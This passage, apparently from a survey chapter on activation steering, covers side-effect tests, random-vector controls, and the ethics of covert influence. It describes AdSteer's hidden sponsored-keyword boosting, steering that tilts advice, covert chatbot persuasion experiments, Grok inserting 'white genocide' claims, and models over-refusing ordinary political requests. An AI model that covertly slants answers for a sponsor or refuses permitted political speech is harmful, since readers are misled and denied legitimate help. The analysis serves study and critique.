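To limit side effects, they rejected any setting that disturbed ordinary answers too much. Their measure was the KL divergence between the unsteered next-token probabilities p and the steered ones q:

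KL = Σ p log(p/q)

In the first toy example, adding 2 to the logit for "banks" changed the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, a divergence of about 0.27. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting whose average divergence exceeded 0.1 on a set of everyday instructions. Without this filter, steering against hallucination worked better but often had more than twice the side effects.

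They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt resembles the ones it is meant for. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective setting and added few side effects. It did poorly for bias because the bias questions looked so much like everyday prompts that the vector was wrongly applied to those too.

### Vaguer and more contradictory text

Steering can also change how a model presents an argument. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used differences of means to steer three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. The targets were 11 attitudes and behaviors, such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A judge model then compared steered and unsteered answers on 15 properties of the writing.

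To choose these properties, the researchers first had the judge list every difference it noticed in 288 pairs of answers, which produced 1,028 suggestions. One person merged the suggestions into 26 properties, and the researchers kept the 15 on which the judge and a human rater agreed well enough.

Of 495 combinations of model, target and property, 424 showed a statistically significant change. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94 percent of the tests for that property and more contradictory in 91 percent. Formality and the use of evidence changed less predictably. Steered answers used less evidence in 49 percent of the tests for that property and more in 33 percent.

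Measuring perplexity would not have revealed most of this, since its correlation with the 15 properties never exceeded 0.38. A fluent answer with less evidence and more hedging can look normal. In a summary or advice, such a change could matter more than a clumsy sentence.

Some of the ambiguity may come from the choice of target. A model pushed toward an attitude it would normally reject might well contradict itself, but a vector for a business topic may not have the same effect.

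Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo the changes with a second vector:

h′ = h + αv + sβu

Here v is the original steering vector and u is a vector for a property such as formality. The sign s is +1 to restore the property or −1 to remove it, and β is proportional to the size of α. The correction returned the property to its unsteered score in 78 percent of cases, and the model kept its steered preference in about 93 percent.

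These figures are optimistic. The researchers corrected only answers where a property had gone from absent to strong or the reverse, and they increased the correction step by step until it worked. When a person read 484 of the successful corrections, 74 percent were free of defects and 16 percent repeated themselves. If that sample is typical, only about 58 percent of all attempts produced a corrected answer without defects. Removing a property was also easier than restoring it. The researchers could remove excess reasoning 96 percent of the time but restored missing reasoning only 63 percent of the time. Lowering the strength or using a better vector is probably safer than correcting with a second vector.

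### Checking that the vector deserves the credit

Any large enough push to the hidden states will change the output, so a change in the right direction doesn't prove that the vector represents the attribute. The usual control is to steer with random vectors. Luo and colleagues did this for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The vector moved the model's preference for the correct answer by 4.23, and none of 320 random directions moved it as much. But one random direction in twenty moved it by more than 2.35, so without the control, a shift of 2 would have looked like a modest success.

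Most experimenters give the random vectors the same length as the steering vector. Luo and colleagues argue that this is unfair because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They instead scale each vector to produce a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated text.

A stricter-looking control swaps the positive and negative texts in randomly chosen pairs and recomputes the difference of means. Four of 320 such vectors moved the preference more than the real vector did, but all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. When most pairs differ along a shared direction, random swaps rarely cancel it exactly, and rescaling makes whatever remains as strong as the original. Researchers who use shuffled vectors should therefore report their cosine similarity to the real one.

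SteerScope includes a control made by splitting the examples at random. On prose concepts in the 9B model, two published methods, AUSteer and Spherical Steering, gained less on the harmonic mean than this control did.

A steering vector may encode the format of the examples used to build it, and a comparison with random vectors can't reveal this. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social behavior, where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed which letter stood for which meaning. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering raised the score of the letter originally paired with the intended meaning by 3.00 relative to its rival, while the intended meaning's score fell by 0.33. In all five rearrangements, steering favored the original letter more than the intended meaning.

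On another dataset, however, about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same steering can lead to different conclusions. Much of the evidence on bias and political views comes from multiple-choice questions, so it is a better guide to what might go wrong than to what a steered model will write.

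### A test list

1. **Unsteered baseline.** Run the original model on the same prompts with the same settings. Repeat the run with different random draws to see how much the scores vary by chance.
2. **Prompting baseline.** Try a carefully written instruction and a blunt one, and put both through every test below. A vector that expresses the attribute less than the prompt and causes more side effects isn't worth using.
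3. **Random-vector control.** Steer with at least 20 random directions, scaled to the same KL divergence on unrelated text. With fewer than that, one can't tell whether the real vector beats 95 percent of them.
4. **Held-out prompts.** Use only prompts that played no part in the tuning. Include open-ended writing, and if the examples were multiple-choice questions, rearrange the answer letters.
5. **Another language.** Use one that real users are likely to write in. Score relevance and fluency separately from the attribute, and have a fluent speaker read some of the answers.
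6. **Capability and bias checks.** Test knowledge and math, then bias in areas that seem unrelated to the attribute, including political opinion. Read pairs of steered and unsteered answers side by side for lost evidence and new contradictions, because a change there may not affect any standard score.

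## Steering readers without their knowledge

Steering a model with a vector can be unfair to the people who read its output, even if tests find no side effects. Suppose a hotel chain steers its travel assistant toward its own hotels, and the answers stay fluent and relevant. The usual scores would hardly change, but a customer who thought the advice was impartial would have good reason to complain.

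A deployer is whoever runs the model for others and decides whether to steer it. Four questions help a deployer judge whether steering wrongs the reader:

1. Does it change what readers believe or do? Simpler wording in a news summary mostly doesn't. The cheerful steering that turned criticism of Finnair into praise does.
2. Do readers know about it? People who chatted with Golden Gate Claude could tell from its name why it kept bringing up a bridge.
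3. Whose interest does it serve? A vector that makes medical advice easier to follow serves the reader, and one that favors a sponsor's drug serves the sponsor.
4. Can readers turn it off? This helps only if they know about the steering and if turning it off doesn't cost them much.

In the philosophical literature on manipulation, the second question gets the most attention.

### The argument that hidden influence is manipulation

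Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion openly offers a person arguments or incentives. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but the person still understands what is happening. Manipulation, they argue, is hidden influence on a person's decisions. Their case against it runs roughly as follows:

1. People act autonomously when they act for reasons that they could recognize and endorse as their own.
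2. Someone who knows about an influence can weigh it, discount it or resist it.
3. Someone who doesn't know about it can't do this, and so acts partly for another person's reasons while believing that the decision is their own.
4. Deliberately hiding an influence on someone's decision therefore undermines that person's autonomy.
5. Undermining autonomy is a harm in itself, even if the person ends up better off.

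They illustrate this with two groups of friends. The first group parades martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. That person may give in, but knows what the friends are doing and still makes the choice. The second group secretly agrees to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Only the second group has manipulated anyone, although its influence led to the better decision. The fifth premise doesn't rule out all manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulating a kidnapper to save a victim might be justified, because other considerations can outweigh the harm.

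The third premise faces an obvious difficulty because nobody knows everything that shapes their decisions. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette pack can guess that health officials put it there to discourage smoking, and doesn't need to know the psychology behind it. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense. By this standard, the hotel chain has to correct its customers' assumption that the recommendations are impartial, but doesn't have to explain hidden states to them.

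Another objection is that the person might have made the same choice anyway. Susser and colleagues answer that people care about making their own choices as well as about the results. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to pick the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better.

It can also be impossible to prove that a hidden influence affected a particular decision, so Susser and colleagues focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. Such practices hide the influence, exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and target particular people. Only the hiding is necessary, but targeting makes a practice more worrying.

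Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one example, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see that he wants her to feel guilty, and she cancels the trip anyway. Susser and colleagues would say that she either could not resist, which would make it coercion, or gave in to a bad reason. Neither description seems quite right for an ordinary guilt trip.

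Klenk also points out that if manipulation is defined as successfully hidden influence, a salesperson's trick stops counting as manipulation when the customer sees through it, even though the salesperson has done nothing differently. Policymakers might then prefer teaching the public to spot tricks over restraining the people who use them. Judging practices instead of outcomes avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't address the guilt trip.

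Klenk thinks manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person reasons for it. This describes a lot of steering. A positive-sentiment vector makes "praised" more likely whether or not the source contains praise, and a deployer who tunes only for sentiment can't tell whether it does. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often influence young children this way. But if he is right, telling readers about the steering isn't enough, and a deployer should also check that the answers give them real reasons.

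### AdSteer and sponsored words inside the answer

Native advertising looks like the content around it. Susser and colleagues call it an especially clear example of a manipulative practice, because readers have to be unusually alert to recognize an ad and judge it as one. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) brings native advertising to language models by changing a frozen model's logits as it generates text.

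For each question, the program first finds suitable ads by comparing the question with short phrases attached to each ad, such as "improve analytical writing". It then loads the ads' keywords, which include brand and product names. The model writes normally until it happens to produce the first two tokens of a keyword. From the third token on, the program raises the logits of tokens that would continue the keyword:

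new logit = old logit + Λα

Here α sets the size of the bonus and Λ makes it fade. Λ starts at 1, and after each step the program multiplies it by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1. A small trained network chooses α and λ at every step. If α stays at 2 and λ at 0.7, the bonuses are 2, 1.4, 0.98 and 0.69. After that, Λ falls below 0.3 and the steering stops. It also stops when the keyword is complete or the model writes something else.

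This intervention seems too weak to introduce a brand that the model would never otherwise mention. The published token counts suggest that some of the advertising may also reach the model through the prompt. On product searches, AdSteer's input averaged 425 tokens, compared with 5 for a method that answers the question first and inserts an ad afterward.

When several ads compete for the same opening, the program ranks them by

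score = bid × keyword value × the model's probability for the first token

For keywords of the same type, an advertiser that bids four times as much can beat a brand that the model is three times as likely to mention. Advertisers pay only if the whole keyword appears in the answer.

Lin and colleagues tested AdSteer with Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions and report an average gain of 14.1 percent in overall score over the best competing method:

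| Questions | Best competing method | Best AdSteer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | 75.6 | 82.0 | 8.5% |
| General chatbot questions | 72.0 | 74.1 | 2.9% |
| Product searches | 59.2 | 77.6 | 31.1% |

Most of the average gain comes from product searches. Each row also uses a different version of AdSteer. The version that did best on general chatbot questions would have averaged a gain of about 12.8 percent by itself.

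The overall score averages six ratings from a judge model, with no human raters. One of the six is trust, which is high when readers wouldn't suspect hidden motives behind the answer. On product searches, AdSteer scored up to 83.5 for trust, while no competing method scored above 37.5. But the judge was given only the question and the answer, not the fact that an advertiser had paid for a mention, so disguising an ad well earns it a high trust score.

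In an answer about how politicians misuse statistics, AdSteer put its sponsor, the website FiveThirtyEight, in a reading list next to Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution. When asked about herbal supplements for bloating, it included a sponsored product in a list of recommendations and mentioned it again in the tips. Lin and colleagues criticize a competing method because its promotional sentence reads like a separate ad, but that separation helps readers recognize the advertising.

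Lin and colleagues don't discuss labeling or test whether readers would trust a labeled answer. Labels would be easy to add because the program already records each completed keyword for billing. But readers who saw a label beside a product would learn only that someone paid for the mention, not which product the model would have recommended otherwise.

OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it always labels them clearly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages each day. Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* reports that the ads appear below the answer and describes Anthropic's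 Claude as ad-free.

AdSteer would break OpenAI's promise even with perfect labels, because the advertiser's payment changes the answer itself. Labels can also become less noticeable over time. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* says a gray background and the word "Sponsored" barely set ChatGPT's ads apart, and notes that Google's colored ad backgrounds eventually faded to white.

As published, AdSteer does badly on all four questions. It is designed to influence what people buy without disclosure, mainly benefits the advertiser and the company running the model, and has no off switch. Lin and colleagues would reply that advertising benefits readers by paying for free access. That is a good argument for having ads, but ads outside the answer can pay for free access too.

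### Six models on 220 contested questions

A model's answer can lean toward one side without any payment or added vector. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured this on 220 questions with no agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering and how far to trust AI.

Each model first had to pick between two opposing positions on a question, six times. The position it picked most often was called its "own side", a term that describes its behavior in this test and doesn't imply a belief.

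The models then got three other kinds of request in fresh conversations. The first asked for the strongest argument for a given side. In the second, which Pradhan and colleagues call the hypothetical framing, the user said someone had asked them a question, and that they were leaning toward one side and wanted help thinking it through. The third was similar, but the user had to make the decision personally.

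Two judge models scored every reply from −4 to 4, with positive numbers for replies that favored the model's own side. Suppose the model picks a single repository for a team's code. Its reply scores 3 when the user already agrees and −1 when the user prefers several repositories. The average of the two scores, 1, measures how far the replies lean toward the model's own side. Half the difference between them, 2, measures how far the replies shift toward the user's view.

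When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no pull toward their own. They behaved very differently in the hypothetical framing:

| Model | Pull toward own side, policy | Pull toward user's view, policy | Replies critical of the user's view, all topics (%) | Critical replies stating a view as the model's own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
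| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 40 | 1 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 54 | 42 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 19 | 0 |

Of the replies that criticized only the user's side, 85 percent did not state a view as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for most of the exceptions, and without it the figure would be about 95 percent. Replies criticized the user's position 46 percent of the time when it conflicted with the side the model picked, and 16 percent of the time when the two matched.

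However, the 85 percent includes replies that hide very little. When asked about canceling student debt, Grok began with "No" whichever way the user leaned. The reply counts as undisclosed because Grok didn't present this as its own opinion, but any reader could see which side it took and argue back.

Claude Sonnet 5's replies about code repositories are closer to hidden influence. It offered to "pressure-test" each user's view, which sounds neutral, but both replies favored a single repository. In a few cases, criticism may just be good advice. For example, the reply to an etiquette question about standing in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing mentioned the seatbelt sign.

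The researchers then used steering to test whether something inside the models caused the lean. This was possible only with the three open-weight models. They took the difference of means between requests that matched the model's own side and requests that conflicted with it, and scaled it to a direction d of size 1. During the prompt and the reply, they changed the hidden states at two layers:

h′ = h − y·kΔ·d

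Here Δ is the distance between the two averages along d, and k is the strength, set to 3 at full dose. The sign y is 1 if the request matches the model's side and −1 if it conflicts, so the push always goes against the model's side.

At full dose in the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score moved from 1.29 to −1.76, so its advice favored the side it had previously rejected. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. Random directions of the same size did not reverse the advice. The steering did not affect replies to requests to argue for a given side, so the models seem to use this information when advising but not when arguing on request. The full dose garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a half dose left 96 percent usable and still moved the advice in the same direction.

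Counter-steering could reduce a model's lean, and one version applies it only when a classifier detects a conflict with the user's view. But the same technique would let a deployer bias advice on a contested question without putting an instruction in the prompt that a user or auditor could find.

### How much covert influence achieves

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a tilt like this changes minds. They built their own chatbot service and, after 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, randomly assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then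 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent confidence interval (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the attitude scale was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point change in support could be chance. The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service.

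Exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings got over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert persuasion was also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

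The length of a message probably matters a good deal to how persuasive it is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat championship debaters and professional canvassers in open conversation, mainly by supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could tie with it.

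The comparison of 1 point with 21 doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker, because the open conversation was also longer and stayed on one subject. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues separates these factors better. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favorably to some of them. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert influence seems to work better when the user is already discussing the subject.

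This matters for advertising and advice because someone who asks which supplement to buy has already raised the subject, so a sponsored answer can promote a product right away. The political experiment provides little evidence of how well AdSteer would sell supplements, and Lin and colleagues didn't measure purchases.

Secrecy helps keep people from discounting an influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short message warned some of them that the model was biased against their side, and this made the model less persuasive to them. The result supports the premise that people can resist an influence they know about. However, Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably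 reduce its influence on them.

People may also notice undisclosed influence. In the covert group, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Cruder attempts are easier to spot. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. A company that seeks a larger covert effect is therefore more likely to be discovered.

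These results come from a study in which the system prompt gave the model a restrained instruction, and participants knew they were being studied and might encounter persuasive information. The effect could be larger if a company trained a model to persuade or slanted its answers on many related subjects at once. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so they would expect a smaller effect in a heated election.

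A small effect can still matter in a close vote. Susser and colleagues judge a practice by what the deployer is trying to do, so for them the wrong doesn't depend on the size of the effect. The evidence still affects how urgently anyone should act, and so far it gives more reason to worry about covert influence in product recommendations and personal advice than in passing political remarks.

### The objection that every model already leans

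Someone might defend covert steering by pointing out that no model is neutral. Developers choose the training text, and human raters prefer some answers to others. If every answer already leans some way, a deployer who adds a steering vector only replaces one lean with another.

Some lean is probably unavoidable, as Pradhan and colleagues accept, but that doesn't make every lean equally acceptable. Susser and colleagues face a similar objection, that upbringing and culture shape everyone's choices anyway. They answer that this differs from someone deliberately aiming a hidden influence at particular people. On their account, a lean that developers neither intended nor concealed isn't manipulation, although it can still mislead. The hotel chain, however, uses its vector deliberately and chooses not to disclose it.

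Developers can't defend a lean as accidental forever. Once a company has measured a lean, it can choose to reduce it, disclose it or leave it alone, so a lean that the company keeps for profit and tells nobody about is deliberate.

The six models also show that a model can have a lean without passing it on to readers, since all of them could argue for either side on request. Disclosure is possible too. Claude Sonnet 5 stated a view as its own in 42 percent of its critical replies, and replies that disclosed a view were at least as forceful as those that didn't. A developer can therefore be open about a model's leans without first removing them all.

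The objection does show that an unsteered model is a poor standard for honest advice. Counter-steering, which is also steering, could make advice more balanced at the right strength. A better test is whether the steering makes readers' reasonable assumptions about the answer false. People who ask for a hotel assume that nobody has rigged the list. If the chain's assistant states at the top of its answers that it favors the chain's own hotels, customers can take that into account and look elsewhere.

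## Whose standards decide what a model may say

Telling readers that a model's output was steered removes the secrecy, but it doesn't settle whether the attribute was a good one or who should have chosen it. Even reducing toxic language, a goal hardly anyone opposes, requires someone to decide what counts as toxic.

### Detoxification and dialect

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making the medium-sized GPT-2 less toxic. The first two were PPLM and GeDi. The third fine-tuned the model on harmless comments, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic. All four relied on online comments that people had labeled as toxic or nontoxic.

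Every method reduced toxicity. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets, using perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse. Some tweets came in pairs with the same content, one in African American English and one in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. Others mentioned minorities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Unsteered GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English that it had on White-Aligned English, and strong GeDi steering raised that ratio to nearly 400.

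Crowdworkers also noticed the damage when they compared detoxified continuations of 100 tweet openings with continuations from unsteered GPT-2. When the opening was in African American English, they were only half as likely to prefer GeDi's text for staying on topic as when it was in White-Aligned English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups turn up disproportionately in text labeled toxic. GeDi's formula can then make those names less likely to appear in the output. Suppose its small model gives "Muslim" a probability of 0.002 in toxic text and 0.0005 in nontoxic text. The word's nontoxic score is 0.0005 / 0.0025, or 0.2, and GeDi multiplies the word's original probability by 0.2 to the power ω. At ω = 0.3, the word keeps 62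 percent of its probability before rescaling. At ω = 3, it keeps less than 1 percent, even in a sentence about a Muslim holiday.

The exact figures are out of date, and part of the overall rise in perplexity came from training on comments and testing on tweets. But the cause isn't specific to GPT-2 or these four methods. LM-Steer's toxicity matrix, also trained on labeled comments, had a direction that grouped "destructive" with "disabled".

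Xu and colleagues suggest better labeling and training methods that resist biased data, though they note that these methods were still far from perfect. For a steering vector, an easy precaution is to write contrast pairs in which both texts use the same dialect and mention the same group, so that only the insult differs. Scoring the output separately for each dialect is still necessary, because an average over all users can hide worse results for a few of them.

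### Silence and slant on political subjects

Political content is harder because people disagree about the goal as well as the side effects. Audits that look only at a model's output can at least show where models differ.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, the four models from Chinese developers refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The refusal rate of the five American models never exceeded 2.8 percent.

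Counting refusals misses answers that are false or leave out key facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But the rate for two of the other Chinese models was about 8 percent, so Chinese and American models differ less consistently on this measure than on refusals.

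China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", but Pan and Xu don't claim that the rules caused the refusals. They do have evidence against two other explanations. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker Chinese models can't fully explain it. Switching from Chinese to English also changed refusal rates less than switching to an American model did, so Chinese-language training text can't be the whole cause either.

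American models have their own silences. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten models from six developers. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked them in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five places that punish criticism of authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). They refused 14 percent of requests about five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The average hides large differences between models:

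| Model | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy" but says it can't determine the cause of the refusals. The flyer prompt placed the protest inside the country and gave no hint that the user was elsewhere, so some refusals may reflect caution about the protester's risk of prison. Local law doesn't easily explain the results for Taiwan. Its speech protections are strong, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places.

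The reasons models give for refusing don't help identify whose standards they apply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, it cited a rule that applied to political figures in any country, but it then produced every flyer the Board requested about Donald Trump and King Charles.

The user's language can change the answer as well. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 88 percent of comparisons for Claude Opus and 84 percent for GPT-4o, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. The researchers also trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, after which it gave a more Beijing-friendly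 answer than before nearly 80 percent of the time. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model, but nobody outside the companies can check how much it shifted the commercial models.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) looked for slant on a much wider range of subjects, testing 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A classifier trained on the for and against passages then measured where the neutral ones fell between them. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation, mostly because its effect varied by topic, and the choice of model accounted for only 12 percent.

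Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that a model's origin mattered more than the language, but they chose subjects that China censors and counted refusals. Amayuelas and colleagues chose subjects such as public transport and climate change, on which models refused only about 1 percent of requests. Origin seems to matter more for what a model leaves out about its own government, and language for the slant of what it writes.

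Wording has a much larger effect than either pattern. In *Clash of Languages*, 88 percent of the variation came from differences between prompts within the same model, language and topic, so a single biased answer is poor evidence of a model's politics.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested for even-handedness

In late 2025, two developers published tests of their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades every reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

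The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for political bias than the earlier GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be higher. If one reply in 100 were political, up to 1 percent of the political replies could be biased.

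Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides on the same topic, such as a request for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and another for an essay supporting Republican health policy. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the two replies were equally helpful. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic calls the differences among the top four very small.

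The grader's verdicts matched GPT-5's on 92 percent of pairs, which eases the suspicion raised by having a company's own model grade its rivals. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on only 85 percent. The two models' verdicts differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

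The two tests reward different behavior. A model that writes equally forceful propaganda for both parties can do well on Anthropic's main measure, while OpenAI's test checks whether the reply to a single slanted question stays balanced. Both concentrate on American politics in English, so they are unlikely to show how a model treats the king of Thailand, for example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94 percent on Anthropic's measure, had the widest gap of any model in the Oversight Board's audit, although the Board used a one-line system prompt instead of Anthropic's own.

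In 2026, Amayuelas and colleagues extended Anthropic's method to 16 languages. Their judge rated 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs uneven, and every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Uneven pairs favored the supporting side, such as the case for environmental policies, 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Another judge rated only about 3 percent of pairs uneven, so the ranking of topics is more reliable than the total.

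Other tests measure subtler differences. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares the sentiment of a model's writing about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and how much help the model gives. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Its developers found no reliable difference in quality between sides in English across 556 sets of matched prompts, but the model's behavior varied by language.

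### Neutrality, pluralism or an editorial line

All these tests assume that a model should treat opposing sides alike. The best argument for this is respect for the user. Reasonable people disagree about politics, it is hard to know who is right, and a model that favors one side makes it harder for people to make up their own minds. The usual objection is that no neutral position exists, because a moderate answer is also a political position and saying nothing tends to help whoever is already stronger.

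Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept the objection but still want developers to get closer to neutrality. They propose eight ways of doing so:

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no information |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact instead | The fact can look like an endorsement |
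| Reasonable pluralism | The answer includes every reasonable view | Long answers, and weak views can look strong |
| Output transparency | A label describes the answer's slant | The slant remains |
| Uniform neutrality | Every kind of user gets much the same answer | Users have less control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leaning | Users hear their own views back |
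| System transparency | The developer describes the whole model's slant | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models lean in different directions | Users have to compare models |

This approach is useful because it replaces an impossible standard with choices that a developer can make and explain. But the choices conflict, since a socialist and a conservative must get the same answer under uniform neutrality and different answers under reflective neutrality. Someone still has to decide which kind to approximate, which is a large part of the original disagreement.

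Pluralists would stop looking for one neutral answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. Suppose someone asks whether 16-year-olds should vote, and 60 percent of the population says no. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. A distributional model says no in 60 percent of its replies. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, since each person sees only one reply.

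Overton pluralism is attractive for advice on disputed subjects because readers can see the disagreement and judge it for themselves. It may not need a special method either, since *VITAL* (2025) found that ordinary prompting covered more of the relevant values on health questions than a dedicated method for pluralism. The difficulty is deciding which answers are "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it, so a popular falsehood can be presented alongside the facts. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models are bad at this.

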